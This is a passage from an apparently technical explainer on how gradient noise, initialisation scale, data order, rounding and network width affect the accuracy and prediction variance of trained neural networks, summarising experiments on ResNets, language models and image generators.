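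Other kinds of noise may not bring runs together. Noise of equal size in every direction makes the weights wander along the zero-loss surface, which can increase prediction variance. If the Hessian trace has several local minima on the surface, runs can also settle in different ones. Even with a single minimum, the drift takes about $1/\eta^2$ steps, so shorter runs still depend partly on their initial weights.

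## Does gradient noise have a lasting effect on trained neural networks?

Gradient noise can have a lasting effect on neural networks that train repeatedly on the same data. It weakens the influence of the starting weights and often improves accuracy, although explicit regularisation can produce much of the same effect. When every batch contains fresh data, most of the noise's effect disappears soon after the batch size increases.

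### The scale of the starting weights

In linear regression, SGD never changes the null-space part of the starting weights. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) tested how much the starting weights matter in a real network. They trained ResNet-9, a nine-layer image classifier, on 40,000 CIFAR-10 images for 300 epochs (passes through the training set). They multiplied the random starting weights by 25 different scales between 0.1 and 2.5, where 1 is a common default. They combined each scale with five batch sizes from 16 to 256, ten seeds and five optimisers, for a total of 6,250 networks. The optimisers were SGD, SGD with momentum, Adam, AdamW and Muon, which evens out the singular values of each matrix update. Every run began with a step size of 0.001, which is low for SGD, and gradually reduced it. The reported accuracies come from the epoch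 with the lowest validation loss.

With plain SGD and a batch size of 128, average test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest, a range of 26.5 points before rounding. Yet at every scale the networks eventually classified at least 99.5% of the training images correctly. The range was 4.3 points for Adam, 4.7 for AdamW and 4.0 for Muon. But a small range does not imply high accuracy. With a batch size of 16, Adam scored around 83% at every scale, while SGD reached 88% at the smallest.

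Larger steps made SGD less sensitive to the starting scale. With a batch size of 16, the range fell from 22.8 points at a step size of 0.001 to 9.7 at 0.01 and 4.5 at 0.1. With a batch size of 128, it fell from 26.5 to 23.8 and then 8.1 over the same step sizes. Weight decay had a stronger effect, provided the steps were large enough. At a step size of 0.01, weight decay of strength 0.01 cut the range to 0.3 points for both batch sizes. At a step size of 0.001, the same weight decay still left a range of 18.5 points with a batch size of 128.

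A standard tuned recipe for SGD showed no dependence on the scale, reaching 94.2% at both the smallest and the largest scale with a batch size of 128. The recipe used a step size of 0.1, momentum, weight decay and random data augmentation. Das and colleagues did not try it at the scales in between.

They also ran plain SGD at a constant step size of 0.001 for 5,000 epochs, to check whether the sensitive networks just needed more training. The range stayed at about 26 points with a batch size of 128 and 21.9 with a batch size of 16. This control covers only five scales and one seed. Its accuracies also come from the epoch with the lowest validation loss. In the 300-epoch runs, that epoch came by about epoch 60 on average, even at the largest scale, so the thousands of further epochs may not have affected the reported accuracy. The choice of epoch does not explain the original result, though.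 After all 300 epochs, validation accuracy with a batch size of 128 was still 85.6% at the smallest scale and 61.2% at the largest.

Part of the effect may come from batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs to a fixed variance within each batch. Multiplying the weights of a normalised layer by $c$ leaves its output unchanged and divides its gradient by $c$, so an SGD step changes the direction of the weights $c^2$ times less. For such layers, increasing the scale from 0.1 to 2.5 initially has the same effect as dividing the step size by 625. The poor accuracy at large scales may therefore be due more to very small effective steps, and so very little effective gradient noise, than to any lasting influence of the function the network computed at the start. This would also help to explain why weight decay works, since shrinking the weights makes the effective steps larger again.

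### A clock for SGD noise

Das and colleagues propose that the number of epochs is the wrong measure of how far SGD has erased the influence of its starting weights. Their alternative is a clock that adds up the squared step sizes and divides by the batch size:

$$T_{\mathrm{SGD}}=\frac1b\sum_{t}\eta_t^2 .$$

The formula comes from the two-weight network, where an SGD step with residual $r_t$ multiplies the imbalance $u^2-v^2$ by $1-\eta_t^2r_t^2$. Many small steps together multiply the imbalance by about $\exp(-\sum_t\eta_t^2r_t^2)$. The part of $r_t^2$ that comes from gradient noise is proportional to $1/b$. If the noise is otherwise constant, the exponent is proportional to $T_{\mathrm{SGD}}$.

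Training for $E$ epochs on $n$ examples takes $En/b$ steps. At a constant step size, the clock therefore reaches

$$T_{\mathrm{SGD}}=\frac1b\cdot\frac{En}{b}\cdot\eta^2=En\,\frac{\eta^2}{b^2}.$$

Halving the batch size or doubling the step size makes the clock advance four times as far per epoch. Smaller batches contribute one factor of $1/b$ by making the gradient noise stronger and another by giving more steps per epoch.

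The clock puts the SGD runs without weight decay in nearly the right order:

| Batch size | Step size | Epochs | $En\eta^2/b^2$ | Range of accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.001 | 300 | 0.0007 | 26.5 |
| 128 | 0.001 | 5,000 | 0.012 | about 26 |
| 16 | 0.001 | 300 | 0.047 | 22.8 |
| 128 | 0.01 | 300 | 0.073 | 23.8 |
| 16 | 0.001 | 5,000 | 0.78 | 21.9 |
| 16 | 0.01 | 300 | 4.7 | 9.7 |
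| 128 | 0.1 | 300 | 7.3 | 8.1 |
| 16 | 0.1 | 300 | 470 | 4.5 |

The 300-epoch runs reduced their step size during training, so their true clock values are lower by a factor of about 2.6, but the order does not change. The range hardly changes while the clock is well below 1 and then drops quickly, as expected from exponential decay. The last row is a special case because its networks fitted only 91% of the training labels on average. Several rows come from a single seed.

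Weight decay acts faster, and its cumulative effect depends on $\lambda\sum_t\eta_t$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. In the two-weight network, it multiplies the imbalance by $e^{-2\lambda\sum_t\eta_t}$. For a batch size of 128 and a step size of 0.01, raising $\lambda$ from 0.001 to 0.005 increases $\lambda\sum_t\eta_t$ from 0.94 to 4.7, again ignoring the reduction in step size. With this change, the range fell from 17.4 points to 0.9.

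Das and colleagues present these formulas as a way to organise their experiments, not as a theorem about ResNets. The SGD clock leaves out the size of the residuals. Once a network fits its training labels, the residuals and the gradient noise are tiny, so further steps erase very little, but they advance the clock as much as earlier steps did. Batch size and step size also affect more than the noise, since large full-batch steps shrink the imbalance too.

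Das and colleagues average the accuracy over ten seeds at each scale before comparing scales. Averaging removes any disagreement between seeds at the same scale, so none of these figures measures prediction variance. Each seed also set both the initialisation and the data order, so the experiment could not have separated their contributions.

### Good accuracy without gradient noise

If noise helps SGD find better solutions, full-batch training ought to do worse, and at ordinary settings it does. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training Is Not Necessary for Generalization*, investigated whether other changes could close the gap. They trained ResNet-18 on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images at once and added one modification after another:

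| Training | Updates | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, batch size 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, otherwise similar settings | 300 | 75.42% |
| Longer training, new step-size schedule | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| Also limiting the length of the gradient | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| Also a gradient penalty and larger steps | 3,000 | 95.68% |

The first full-batch run made 300 updates, against 117,000 for SGD. Making more updates and capping the gradient's length, which limits how far the weights move in one update, closed 18 points of the 20-point gap. Most of the original gap therefore came from optimisation and had little to do with which solution noise selects.

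To close the rest, Geiping and colleagues divided the training set into $m$ fixed blocks $B_1,\dots,B_m$ and minimised

$$L(w)+\frac{\eta}{4m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\|\nabla L_{B_j}(w)\|^2,$$

where $L_{B_j}$ is the average loss on block $j$. This is the penalty that SGD with small steps is thought to apply implicitly, as in the theory of when noise leads to sharper solutions. It favours weights at which mini-batches would produce little noise, but nothing about it is random. It worked best with blocks of 32 images. Adding it to ordinary SGD made almost no difference (95.81%), which fits the idea that SGD already has this bias.

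Random noise in the full-batch gradient was a poor substitute for mini-batches. Accuracy was 75% without the noise, 61% with one kind of additive noise and 79% with one kind of multiplicative noise.

These runs still used random data augmentation, which makes the gradient vary from step to step, so Geiping and colleagues also trained on a fixed dataset with ten altered copies of every image. Full-batch training reached 95.11% accuracy and SGD reached 95.20%. Without any augmentation, full-batch training reached 89.17%. SGD reached 84.32% at its default settings and 90.07% after they doubled its step size.

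Good accuracy on this benchmark therefore doesn't require randomness, but the average effect of mini-batches still seems useful, because the best full-batch runs used a penalty that imitates it. Without noise from batches or augmentation, runs that start from the same weights reach the same solution, apart from rounding errors. This removes the prediction variance due to data order but not the variance due to initialisation.

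More recent evidence from language models suggests that noise still helps when data are scarce. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) tuned batch size, step size, weight decay and the number of repetitions together. Validation loss was lowest at an intermediate batch size, smaller than is usual for training on fresh data. The paper suggests that noise from small batches probably limits overfitting to the repeated text. Small batches kept this advantage even with tuned weight decay, but the result does not rule out replacing them with a gradient penalty like Geiping and colleagues'.

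### Training on fresh data

Most large language models train on most of their text only once. Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Implicit Bias*, compared this single-pass training, known as online learning, with repeated passes over a smaller dataset. In their main image experiment, they trained ResNet-18 on either CIFAR-5m, which contains five million synthetic images resembling those in CIFAR-10, or a fixed subset of 50,000. For language, they trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2-small on either web text or a fixed subset of about 100 million tokens.

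The experiments compared runs after equal numbers of updates, which gives larger batches more data per update and separates the effect of noise from the amount of computation. On repeated data, large batches did better at first but small batches eventually overtook them. On fresh data, large batches stayed ahead throughout.

The harm that noise does on fresh data could come from sending SGD towards a different and worse kind of solution, or merely from adding jitter and slowing progress along the same path. Vyas and colleagues favour the second explanation, which they call the golden path hypothesis. They prove it for a quadratic loss with noise of constant size. The gradient is then a linear function of the weights, so the average of many noisy runs follows the noiseless path exactly. In a neural network the gradient is not linear, and noise can also cause a steady drift, as in the theories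 of flat solutions.

In their first test on networks, which measured the loss, they trained GPT-2-small with batches of 64 sequences for 2,880 updates, 60% of the run, and then switched to batches of 512 without changing the step size. The loss dropped sharply, then followed almost the same curve as a run that had used large batches from the start, but shifted to later updates. The noisy run had fallen behind but could still make the same progress. On CIFAR-5m, the curves matched without any shift. When they switched from large to small batches, the loss quickly rose to the small-batch curve.

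Two models can have the same loss and still make different predictions, so the second test compares outputs. If two models assign probabilities $p_k$ and $q_k$ to class or word $k$, the total variation distance between their predictions is

$$\frac12\sum_k|p_k-q_k| .$$

The total variation distance between the probabilities $(0.7,\,0.3)$ and $(0.5,\,0.5)$ is 0.2. Vyas and colleagues averaged this distance over test inputs to compare a run that had switched to large batches with one that had always used them, at points where both had the same loss. As a baseline, they measured the distance between two large-batch runs with different seeds.

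The two distances were nearly identical for both images and text. On CIFAR-5m, this held for a network that switched from batches of 32 to 512 after 1,500 of 12,000 updates. Networks that kept using small batches remained further from the large-batch runs, even at equal loss. The early noise therefore had no detectable lasting effect beyond the usual disagreement between seeds.

But that disagreement is a lenient standard, because the distances would look the same if mini-batch noise moved each run at random to another of the functions that different seeds produce. The test is evidence against a sizeable bias towards a different kind of function, but it cannot measure how much prediction variance data order causes.

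Noise can limit overfitting only where it occurs, which may explain some of the difference between fresh and repeated data. Overfitting is probably not the whole explanation, because Vyas and colleagues found that weight decay can improve results on fresh data too.

### Tests on larger language models

The result of Vyas and colleagues' loss test also holds at a much larger scale. In *Fast Catch-Up, Late Switching*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) increased the batch size partway through training in language models with up to 1.1 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of text. After every increase, the loss soon matched that of a run that had used the larger batch throughout. In one run they raised the batch size in three stages, from 640 to 2,560, and the loss caught up each time.

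Their explanation uses linear regression with a new example for every gradient. Up to constant factors, the avoidable test error after training time $t$ (the number of updates times the step size) is

$$t^{-a}+\frac{\eta\sigma^2}{b},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the label noise and $a$ is smaller for harder tasks. The first term measures what the model has yet to learn and does not depend on the batch size. Two runs with the same number of updates therefore differ only in the second term. After a switch to larger batches, the excess noise from the earlier phase fades as a power of the time since the switch. If the $j$-th largest eigenvalue of the input covariance is proportional to $1/j^2$, the excess falls like one over the square root of that time.

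This is useful in practice because small batches use less text per update. In one set of runs with a fixed amount of text, Wang and colleagues got the lowest final loss by switching after about 70% of the tokens. The theory assumes plain SGD, but most language models are trained with adaptive optimisers. The experiments compare losses rather than predictions, so they extend only Vyas and colleagues' first test.

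A year earlier, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) had reached a compatible result in *Critical Batch Size Revisited* with OLMo, a family of open language models. They continued training from saved checkpoints with larger batches and looked for the largest batch size that gave a similar loss after two billion more tokens. This batch size was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly and then levelled off at about 4,096 documents. When they trained the one-billion-parameter model again and doubled the batch size twice during the run, it reached a slightly lower final loss than the original run with 43% fewer updates.

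Merrill and colleagues multiplied the step size by $\sqrt2$ each time they doubled the batch size, a rule designed to keep the effect of noise under Adam roughly constant. Their result suggests that small batches are not essential for most of training, but it is weaker evidence about what happens when the noise itself falls.

Language models may be a favourable case for the golden path hypothesis. *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025) suggests that their training usually stops far from convergence, while the full gradient is still large compared with the noise. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) says that the conditions under which the hypothesis holds are still an open question. Those conditions will matter more if developers run short of new text and have to train on the same text more than once.

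## Which source of randomness makes trained networks disagree?

No single source of randomness accounts for most of the disagreement between trained networks. In standard image classifiers, varying just one of the initialisation, data order or data augmentation produces about as much disagreement as varying everything. Changing one starting weight by the smallest amount a computer can store has about the same effect. In language models and image generators, the sources seem to differ more, but their effects still overlap, so gradient noise has no fixed share of the total.

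### Varying one seed at a time

In the standard experiment, researchers fix every random seed except one, repeat training with many values of that seed, and compare the spread of the results with the spread when everything varies. No seed controls rounding differences on a graphics processor (GPU), but software can often switch them off, which slows training somewhat.

For classifiers, the simplest measure of spread is the disagreement rate, the share of test inputs to which two runs assign different classes. This is a form of prediction variance. If a fraction $p_c$ of runs assign an input to class $c$, two independent runs disagree on it with probability

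$$1-\sum_c p_c^2=\sum_c p_c(1-p_c).$$

Each term on the right is the variance of an output that is 1 when a run predicts class $c$ and 0 otherwise. The split into separate effects and an interaction therefore applies to disagreement rates. Varying $A$ alone measures $V_A+V_{AB}$, and subtracting that from the total variance gives $V_B$.

Jordan (2023) points out in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets* that early experiments seemed to contradict one another. Fort and colleagues (2019) found that when the step size was below its best value, data order changed predictions less than initialisation did. Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2021) found that fixing the data order had no effect on disagreement, while fixing the initialisation reduced it. Bouthillier and colleagues (2021) reported that data order mattered more than initialisation.

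Some of this conflict may come from differences in the question asked rather than in the networks. If fixing the data order does not change disagreement, $V_{\text{order}}$ is close to zero. But data order could still produce a lot of disagreement through its interaction with initialisation, as in the product of two coin tosses. The step size probably matters too, since small steps preserve more of the influence of the starting weights.

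### A change of one bit

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, offered a different explanation. They trained a 14-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 500 epochs, with 100 runs for each condition:

| What differed between runs | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Initialisation | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Data order | 0.25 | 10.6% |
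| Data augmentation | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| GPU rounding | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| All of the above | 0.26 | 10.7% |
| One bit of one starting weight | 0.21 | 10.6% |

For the last row, they changed one randomly chosen first-layer weight in each run to the next number the computer can represent, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313, and kept everything else identical. In one pair of runs that differed only in this way, test accuracy was 0.2 points apart after one epoch, 2.3 after two and 10.4 after three. The runs produced different networks, although both finished at about 90% accuracy.

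The disagreement rates imply that nearly all the variance comes from interactions between the sources of randomness. Varying only the initialisation gives the full 10.7%, so the other sources explain almost nothing after averaging over initialisations. Varying only the data order gives 10.6%, which leaves about 0.1 percentage points for the separate effect of initialisation. The effect of a particular data order depends on the starting weights, much as in the coin example, so it does not push the predictions in any consistent direction.

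This interpretation depends on the fixed seeds being typical. Summers and Dinneen repeated some of their experiments with two other fixed values and reached the same general conclusions, but running every combination of seeds would have taken too much computation.

They found the same pattern in a small recurrent language model, where a one-bit change led to disagreement on 17.7% of predictions and redrawing every source of randomness led to 17.4%. For ResNet-18 on ImageNet, a much larger image dataset, the rates were 20.6% and 20.7%. The one-bit change had a smaller effect on easier problems and simpler networks. On MNIST it produced 0.30% disagreement, against 0.56% for all sources together, and a network with one convolutional hidden layer on CIFAR-10 showed a similar gap.

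Summers and Dinneen also looked for ways to make training less sensitive. They changed the step size, the momentum and the length of training, replaced SGD with Adam, and capped the length of the gradient. None of these changes reduced the variability, but averaging the predictions of five snapshots from a single run lowered the disagreement rate from 10.7% to 6.1%.

### How training amplifies a tiny difference

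Suppose that two runs use the same batches and their weights differ by a small vector $\delta_t$. After one more SGD step, the difference is approximately

$$\delta_{t+1}\approx(I-\eta H_t)\,\delta_t,$$

where $H_t$ is the Hessian of the loss on the current batch. In linear regression, $H_t$ has no negative eigenvalues, so a step of moderate size cannot enlarge the difference. In a neural network it can have a negative eigenvalue $-\mu$. The part of the difference along that eigenvector is then multiplied by $1+\eta\mu$, and small differences can grow quickly over many steps.

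Training can greatly amplify a small difference in initial weights, as in the two-weight network that predicts $uvx$. One run starts at $(10^{-10},10^{-10})$ and another at $(-10^{-10},-10^{-10})$. Both train on a single example with input 1 and label 1, using a step size of 0.1. Near zero, each step multiplies the weights by about 1.1. After about 260 steps, the first run is close to $(1,1)$ and the second is close to $(-1,-1)$. The initial difference has grown by a factor of ten billion, although a single training example produces no gradient noise.

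Gradient noise can easily trigger instability, but so can anything else that alters the weights early in training. Summers and Dinneen therefore expect every source of randomness to produce at least as much variability as a one-bit change. Jordan observed a similar effect from changing only the first batch, or only the numerical precision of the first step.

The sources of variance are much easier to tell apart in linear models, which lack the instability of deep networks. When Summers and Dinneen trained a linear classifier on CIFAR-10, a one-bit change altered no test predictions. Redrawing the initialisation alone produced 0.5% disagreement, whereas redrawing everything produced 5.5%. The other sources, including data order and augmentation, therefore added about 5 points.

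### The effect of training length

Jordan repeated the single-seed experiment, again with ResNets on CIFAR-10 but with many more runs, and found that the result depends on how long training lasts. After one epoch, varying a single source of randomness produced 25 to 40% less variance in test accuracy than varying initialisation, data order and augmentation together. After 64 epochs, the difference had almost disappeared. Across 4,000 runs for each condition, the standard deviation was 0.158 points with only the initialisation varying and 0.160 with everything varying.

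In a second experiment, Jordan multiplied one random starting weight by 1.001 and kept all the seeds the same. In short training runs, this small change led to disagreement on 7.0 to 7.5% of predictions, while runs with entirely different seeds disagreed on about 8.5%. With 128 epochs, the rates were 5.14% and 5.19%, respectively.

The gap between the two rates estimates how much of the variance the seeds explain after averaging over tiny perturbations. It is 12 to 18% in the short trainings and about 1% at 128 epochs. After a short training, two runs with the same seeds therefore still share something that a small perturbation has not erased. Comparisons between initialisation and data order could easily differ between short and long trainings, which may explain some of the early conflict.

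### When a perturbation still matters

A training run becomes less sensitive to perturbations as it proceeds. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) measured this in *The Butterfly Effect* by training a network for some time, copying it, perturbing one copy, and then training both to the end on identical batches with identical augmentation. Earlier experiments of this kind gave the two copies different batches after the split, which mixed the effect of the perturbation with that of continuing noise.

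Kwok and colleagues used two kinds of perturbation. One was an extra gradient step on a random batch, rescaled to a chosen size, and the other was Gaussian noise spread over all directions. They compared the finished networks in four ways:

- the Euclidean distance between their weights;
- the loss barrier between them;
- the loss barrier after reordering the hidden units of one network to match the other;
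- the similarity of the two networks' internal responses to the same images.

The loss barrier measures how much the training loss rises on the straight line between two sets of weights $w$ and $w'$:

$$\max_{0\le a\le1}\Big[L\big(aw+(1-a)w'\big)-aL(w)-(1-a)L(w')\Big].$$

A barrier near zero suggests that both runs ended in the same low-loss region, but a high barrier does not prove that the networks make different predictions. In the two-weight network, $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ compute the same function, yet the loss at their midpoint, $(0,0)$, is $\frac12$. Larger networks have similar symmetries, because reordering their hidden units changes the weights but not the outputs. The third measure is meant to account for these symmetries.

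For a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, a perturbation at the start of training led to a high barrier even when it was only 0.01% of the scale of the starting weights, and changing one weight was enough. The same perturbations had much less effect 0.5% of the way through training. By the halfway point, only perturbations of about 10% of the initial scale still produced a barrier. Gaussian noise and an extra gradient step both led to high barriers at the start. Later in training, networks tolerated Gaussian noise better than a gradient step of the same size, so the direction of the perturbation matters as well as its size.

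Reordering the hidden units did not lower the barriers, and networks separated by higher barriers had less similar internal responses. Kwok and colleagues conclude that the runs probably learned different functions, although their matching method may have missed a better reordering. They also found that the distance between the weights did not grow exponentially over training. The equation for $\delta_t$ can therefore explain why small differences grow at first, but not how the runs separate later.

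Summers and Dinneen's results seem to conflict with such a short sensitive period. They trained networks identically for some number of epochs before letting one source of randomness vary. Even when they waited 50 of the 500 epochs, final accuracy varied almost as much as if the source had varied from the start, and the spread declined only gradually as they waited longer. But their runs received different noise for the rest of training, while Kwok and colleagues applied one perturbation and then kept the noise identical. The measures also differ. Kwok and colleagues found that two networks with no barrier between them could still have different internal responses, so late noise may change individual predictions without sending a run to a different region.

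Training is usually far more stable when it starts from a pre-trained network. Longer pre-training made fine-tuning more stable for image models, but not always for language models. When Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language model from 2018, on two reasoning tasks, the checkpoint with the most pre-training had the highest barriers. In some cases, fine-tuning OLMo on mathematics problems also became less stable after longer pre-training.

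### Language models

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) separates the effects of initialisation and data order in a language model with 300 million parameters. Each model made 16 passes over 200 million tokens, in the same order on every pass. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0082 when initialisation and data order both varied, 0.0076 when only initialisation varied and 0.0072 when only data order varied.

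The two single-source variances add up to about 1.6 times the joint variance, which the interaction formula splits as follows:

| Component | Share of the joint variance |
|---|---|
| Separate effect of initialisation | 23% |
| Separate effect of data order | 14% |
| Interaction | 63% |

These percentages are very rough because each condition had only five runs. If the losses are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the first standard deviation runs from about 0.005 to 0.024. The ratio of the data-order variance to the joint variance is 0.77, but its interval runs from about 0.08 to 7. Measuring a variance to within 10% takes about 200 runs, and few people have the compute to do that with large language models.

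Averaging the outputs of several models gives some further evidence that the effects of initialisation and data order overlap. Averaging models that differed in only one of the two gave most of the improvement that came from varying both. Varying data order worked slightly better than varying initialisation, even though it produced the smaller spread in loss. The spread of a score and the disagreement between predictions are related, but a source that produces less of one can produce more of the other.

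Published figures for larger models often do not separate the sources of randomness. For example, *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) reports that random initialisation, data order or both can shift benchmark accuracy by 2 to 4% in models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens.

### Image generators

The image-generation experiments by Dufour and colleagues (2026) include a third source. Their models learn to turn random noise into images, and the training loss adds fresh Gaussian noise to the examples at every step. The researchers trained 24 or 25 models for each condition and scored them by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of a large set of generated images with those of real ones:

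| What differed between runs | Standard deviation of FID | Share of full standard deviation | Share of full variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss noise, initialisation and data order | 0.438 | 100% | 100% |
| Loss noise only | 0.336 | 77% | 59% |
| Initialisation only | 0.294 | 67% | 45% |
| Data order only | 0.221 | 51% | 25% |
| GPU rounding only | 0.047 | 11% | 1% |

The data-order seed had the smallest effect of the three, and much of that effect came from a few unusually bad runs. Most models that differed only in data order had very similar scores.

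The three single-source variances add up to 29% more than the full variance. This excess includes each two-way interaction once and the three-way interaction twice, so if the figures were exact, interactions would make up between 15% and 29% of the full variance. But with about 25 runs per condition, the sampling error is larger than the excess.

Dufour and colleagues provide better evidence with a crossed experiment. They combined 10 initialisations with 15 pairings of data order and loss noise, and ranked the initialisations within each pairing. The average rank correlation between two pairings was 0.36, whereas the rankings would have been almost identical if the effect of initialisation did not depend on the pairing. The initialisation with the best average score came first in only 5 of the 15 pairings, and the one with the worst average came last in 8.

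The correlation also gives a rough estimate of how the 45% in the table divides between initialisation alone and the interaction. Within one pairing, the variance across initialisations is $V_{\text{init}}$ plus the interaction, but only $V_{\text{init}}$ carries over to another pairing. A correlation of 0.36 therefore suggests that a little over a third of the 45% comes from initialisation alone, and the rest, roughly 29% of the full variance, comes from the interaction.

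The last row of the table limits how far the one-bit result generalises. With all the seeds fixed, rounding differences left the weights of most models apart by 5 to 6% of their length but hardly changed FID. In Summers and Dinneen's classifiers, rounding alone produced almost the full spread. FID describes a whole set of images, so models with similar scores may still differ in ways it misses. But FID did vary when the seeds changed, which suggests that this kind of training does not amplify rounding errors enough to match the effect of the other sources.

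### Why gradient noise has no single share

For the 300-million-parameter language model, data order produces 77% of the joint variance when it is the only thing that varies, but giving every run the same data order would remove only 14%. Both figures are correct, apart from sampling error, but they measure different quantities, and the difference between them is the interaction between the two sources of randomness. Dividing the interaction equally between the sources would give data order 46%, but that split is a convention that no experiment can confirm.

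The gap is wider still for the ResNet-14 classifiers. Varying only the data order produces 99% of the disagreement, yet fixing it along with augmentation and GPU rounding removes almost none. Once one source has made the runs diverge, a second adds little disagreement. Fixing the data order therefore makes these networks agree only if everything else is identical down to the last bit.

The answer also depends on what counts as gradient noise. Augmentation and the noise in an image generator's loss make the gradient random, just as data order does. If gradient noise included loss noise, it would account for a much larger share of the disagreement in Dufour and colleagues' experiments.

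Seed experiments resample the gradient noise but don't remove it, so they cannot show how much runs would disagree without it. Even without this noise, full-batch training could amplify a small difference in starting weights, as the two-weight network does. The noise may still affect how much the difference grows. Kwok and colleagues found that training was more stable with batches four times as large, even though both copies of the network received the same batches. Larger batches can also mean fewer updates, so weaker noise is only one possible reason.

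## Does prediction variance shrink as networks get wider?

Variance from initialisation usually shrinks as networks get wider, often in proportion to one over the width, but variance from the training sample does not disappear. The effect of width on variance from gradient noise depends on how the step size changes with width, and most of the theory leaves gradient noise out.

### Measurements at different widths

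Textbooks long taught that larger models have lower bias but higher variance, and in 1992 Geman and others claimed that this holds for neural networks as hidden units are added. In 2018, Neal and colleagues tested the claim on networks with one hidden layer, using SGD with momentum and no weight decay, dropout or data augmentation. They generally kept training long after the networks fitted every training label. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the house-number photographs of SVHN, both bias and variance fell as width increased.

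To find out where the variance came from, they trained 100 networks at each width, using 10 seeds on each of 10 training samples. They made the samples by drawing examples from the original training set with replacement. The variance between seeds on the same sample, which is due to optimisation, fell steadily once the networks were overparameterised. The variance between samples, after averaging over seeds, rose slowly and then levelled off. In wide networks, most of the variance therefore came from the training sample.

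The variance between seeds includes the interaction between optimisation and sampling, so where that variance is close to zero, the interaction must be too. Averaging over 10 seeds leaves a tenth of the variance between seeds in the estimate of sampling variance, so the estimate is too high unless one subtracts that tenth. This inflation matters most in narrow networks, so it could hide some of the rise in sampling variance with width.

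The trend also depended on the step size. With only 100 MNIST examples, variance fell with width when Neal and colleagues tuned the step size for each width, but followed a U-shaped curve when they used a step size of 0.01 throughout. Adding layers instead of hidden units slowly increased variance, although test error rose by only about 0.1 percentage points between 25 and 200 layers.

### What the full-batch runs establish

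Neal and colleagues' theory covers randomness from initialisation but not from mini-batches. They justify this omission by noting that variance still fell with width when they used full-batch gradient descent or LBFGS, a full-batch method that also estimates curvature. This shows that mini-batch noise is not necessary for the trend, at least on the 100 MNIST examples they tested.

It does not establish that mini-batch noise adds little variance, or that its contribution shrinks with width. Two curves can both fall while one stays well above the other. Testing either claim would require separate seeds for initialisation and data order at each width. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff*, Neal's (2019) master's thesis, calls the variance between seeds "variance due to initialization", but that name is too narrow for SGD runs whose seeds also change the data order.

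### A bound that falls with the number of weights

Neal and colleagues' bound generalises the initialisation term in the linear-regression variance formula. It divides the space of weights into two parts: a subspace in which all learning takes place, and the directions orthogonal to it. The bound rests on two main assumptions:

- Training does not depend on or change the weights in the orthogonal directions.
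- Within the learning subspace, training reaches the same point from every initialisation.

The only randomness left after training is then the orthogonal part of the starting weights. Suppose that each of the $N$ weights starts as an independent Gaussian with variance $1/N$, and that moving the weights by a distance $r$ changes the prediction by at most $Lr$. A function of Gaussian variables that changes this slowly cannot vary much, and for some constant $C$,

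$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x)]\le C\,\frac{L^2}{N}.$$

The bound goes to zero if $L$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt N$.

Linear regression satisfies both assumptions, with the row space as the learning subspace. The two-weight network that predicts $uvx$ satisfies neither in a useful way. With input 1 and label 1, gradient flow from $(2,0)$ ends at $(2.06,\,0.49)$, and from $(0,2)$ it ends at $(0.49,\,2.06)$. The two runs move in directions that together span the plane, so the learning subspace must be the whole plane. The second assumption would then require both runs to end at the same weights, but they don't.

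Neal and colleagues cite evidence that learning in larger networks happens mainly in a small number of directions. This gives some support to the first assumption but has little bearing on the second. In Summers and Dinneen's one-bit experiments, a tiny change in one starting weight led to a network with different predictions, which makes the second assumption look doubtful for deep classifiers.

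The condition on $L$ can also fail. Under the scaling normally used to study the lazy regime, the variance of a very wide network's initial output does not shrink with width. Rescaling the weights to have variance $1/N$ therefore makes $L$ grow at least in proportion to $\sqrt N$, and the bound no longer falls. So the theorem describes one way width could reduce variance, but it does not explain the measurements on its own.

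### The peak where a model first fits its data

In 2020, Adlam and Pennington derived the exact variance of random-feature regression, which trains only the output layer of a two-layer network with $h$ hidden units. Their result applies in the limit where the width, the number of training examples $n$ and the input dimension all grow in proportion. They assumed Gaussian inputs and used the exact regression solution rather than SGD.

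Their formulas simplify a great deal in some cases. Take labels of variance 1 without noise, inputs with two-thirds as many dimensions as there are training examples, and an activation function whose best linear approximation explains half of its variance. For an unpenalised fit with $h>n$, the formulas then give a variance of $\frac1{20}$ from sampling alone, at any width. Initialisation and its interaction with sampling together contribute

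$$\frac{n}{2(h-n)}.$$

| Width ÷ training examples | Sampling alone | Initialisation alone | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 4.78 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.021 | 0.034 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.003 |

The pattern resembles Neal and colleagues' measurements. In wide models, the variance between initialisations is roughly inversely proportional to width, while the sampling variance is constant. As $h$ approaches $n$, where the model first has enough features to fit its data exactly, the total variance grows without limit, and nearly all of it comes from the interaction between initialisation and sampling.

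This happens because the feature matrix is nearly singular there. Fitting the labels requires very large weights along one or a few directions, which depend on both the random features and the training inputs. Averaging over either the features or the inputs lets the large errors cancel, just as the product of two random signs averages to zero when one is fixed and the other varies.

Label noise raises the peak but does not cause it. In the example, noise of variance $\sigma^2$ adds $\sigma^2/5$ to the sampling variance and $\sigma^2n/(h-n)$ to the variance from the interaction between sampling and initialisation.

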